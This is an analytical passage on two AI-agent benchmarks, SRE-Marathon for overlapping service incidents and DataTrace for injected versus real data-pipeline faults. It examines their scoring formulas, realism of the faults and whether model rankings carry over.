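SREGym gives an agent one incident at a time, but engineers may face several at once and have to decide which alerts belong to the same incident. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a live service for 90 minutes and injects about 60 faults during the first hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, and the peak is ten or 11. The agent starts work every two minutes and sees all the alerts so far, but nobody tells it when a fault begins.

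Tian and colleagues try to make their faults representative in two ways. Their code faults are side effects of plausible changes and pass the service's unit tests, so they meet the dependability researchers' condition that faults escape at least some ordinary testing. They also roughly match the mix of fault categories that an earlier study found among incidents at a large cloud service, including 27.0% code bugs, 16.4% dependency problems and 12.5% configuration bugs. This gives some support to the level claim, though the faults within each category may still be easier or harder than real ones.

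The agent earns credit for each fault in three stages: linking it to the right alerts, locating its cause, and repairing it. The score is

M = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/N) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

where N is the number of faults, and a, b and c are 1 if the agent linked, located and repaired a given fault, and 0 otherwise. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, which halves the whole score. The best of the ten methods scored 41.3, and agents almost never completed a repair in time. An agent could score about 41 by linking 48 of 60 faults, locating 24 and repairing only two, so the total says little about how many faults an agent can fix.

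The low repair rate partly reflects the time limit. SRE-Marathon removes each fault after four to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has fixed it, so an agent may get only two to six turns to notice the problem, find its cause and apply a fix. A real defect would normally remain until someone dealt with it. Tian and colleagues say the pace is meant to strain agents, not to imitate a typical hour. The score is therefore better suited to comparing agents under pressure than to estimating how many real incidents the agents would resolve.

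Overlap also makes grading harder. In the three services tested, between 39% and 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault, so an agent can get credit for linking an alert to a fault that didn't cause it.

### Injected and real faults in data pipelines

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) directly compares agents on injected and real faults in data pipelines, which turn raw records into tables and reports through a series of steps. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because an earlier step uses the previous day's exchange rates. Nothing crashes, so the agent has to work backwards from the wrong number to the faulty step.

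DataTrace records whether the agent names the right cause and whether it inspected at least half of the relevant evidence. The second check catches some lucky guesses. When the researchers renamed a column in a pilot test, the resulting error message contained the column's name. GPT-5 identified the cause every time, but in 92% of the runs it had inspected less than half of the relevant evidence. Injected faults that are revealed by an error message can make an agent look better at investigating than it is.

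For the real faults, Kwok and colleagues took faulty database queries that users had asked for help with. In one, the user wanted cards that met at least three of four conditions, but the query required all four. They put each query into an artificial pipeline that they had generated and that otherwise worked.

They made the comparison twice, with different models. The table gives the share of runs in which each model named the right cause, with the number of runs in brackets.

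| Model | Injected faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43% (86) | 70% (20) |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% (86) | 45% (20) |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% (86) | 10% (20) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% (128) | 97.4% (39) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4% (128) | 5.0% (40) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% (128) | 0% (40) |

In both groups of three, the models rank in the same order on injected and real faults, even though the faults were very different. For the first group, the researchers measured the overlap in fault types with the total variation distance:

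D = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ and qₖ are the shares of injected and real faults that belong to type k. The distance is 0 if both sets have the same mix and 1 if they have no type in common. The measured distance was 1. The injected faults included corrupted records and wrongly joined tables, while nearly all the real ones were queries that ran correctly but answered the wrong question. The coverage claim therefore fails completely here, although the ranking claim passes the test.

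It is a weak test, though, because a random ranking of three models would match one time in six. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as DeepSeek's two correct answers on the real faults to Gemini's none. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 14 to nine, but those 20 runs were two attempts at each of only ten incidents, so that gap could easily be chance too. The clearest result is GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over DeepSeek, with 38 correct answers out of 39 against two out of 40.

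Even that lead may depend heavily on how the researchers built the real cases. The user's query always became a report at the end of the pipeline, and that report was always the correct answer. An agent would have scored 100% by always blaming the report and zero by always blaming the source data. Results on 40 incidents of this kind may therefore reflect a model's general habit more than its skill at solving 40 separate problems.

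The agents also needed different information in the two sets. In the injected cases used for the first comparison, the models almost never opened the incident reports and could sometimes succeed without them. In the real cases, only the incident report described what the user wanted, and all three models opened it every time.

The models in each group differ greatly in strength, so the order would be expected to match if general ability determined both scores. The match does not show that injected faults could distinguish two agents of similar ability, which is where the rankings of fault localization tools became unreliable. Injected faults predict the scores themselves much less well than the order. The injected score was 29 points below the real-fault score for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 points above it for DeepSeek, so no single correction would work for both.
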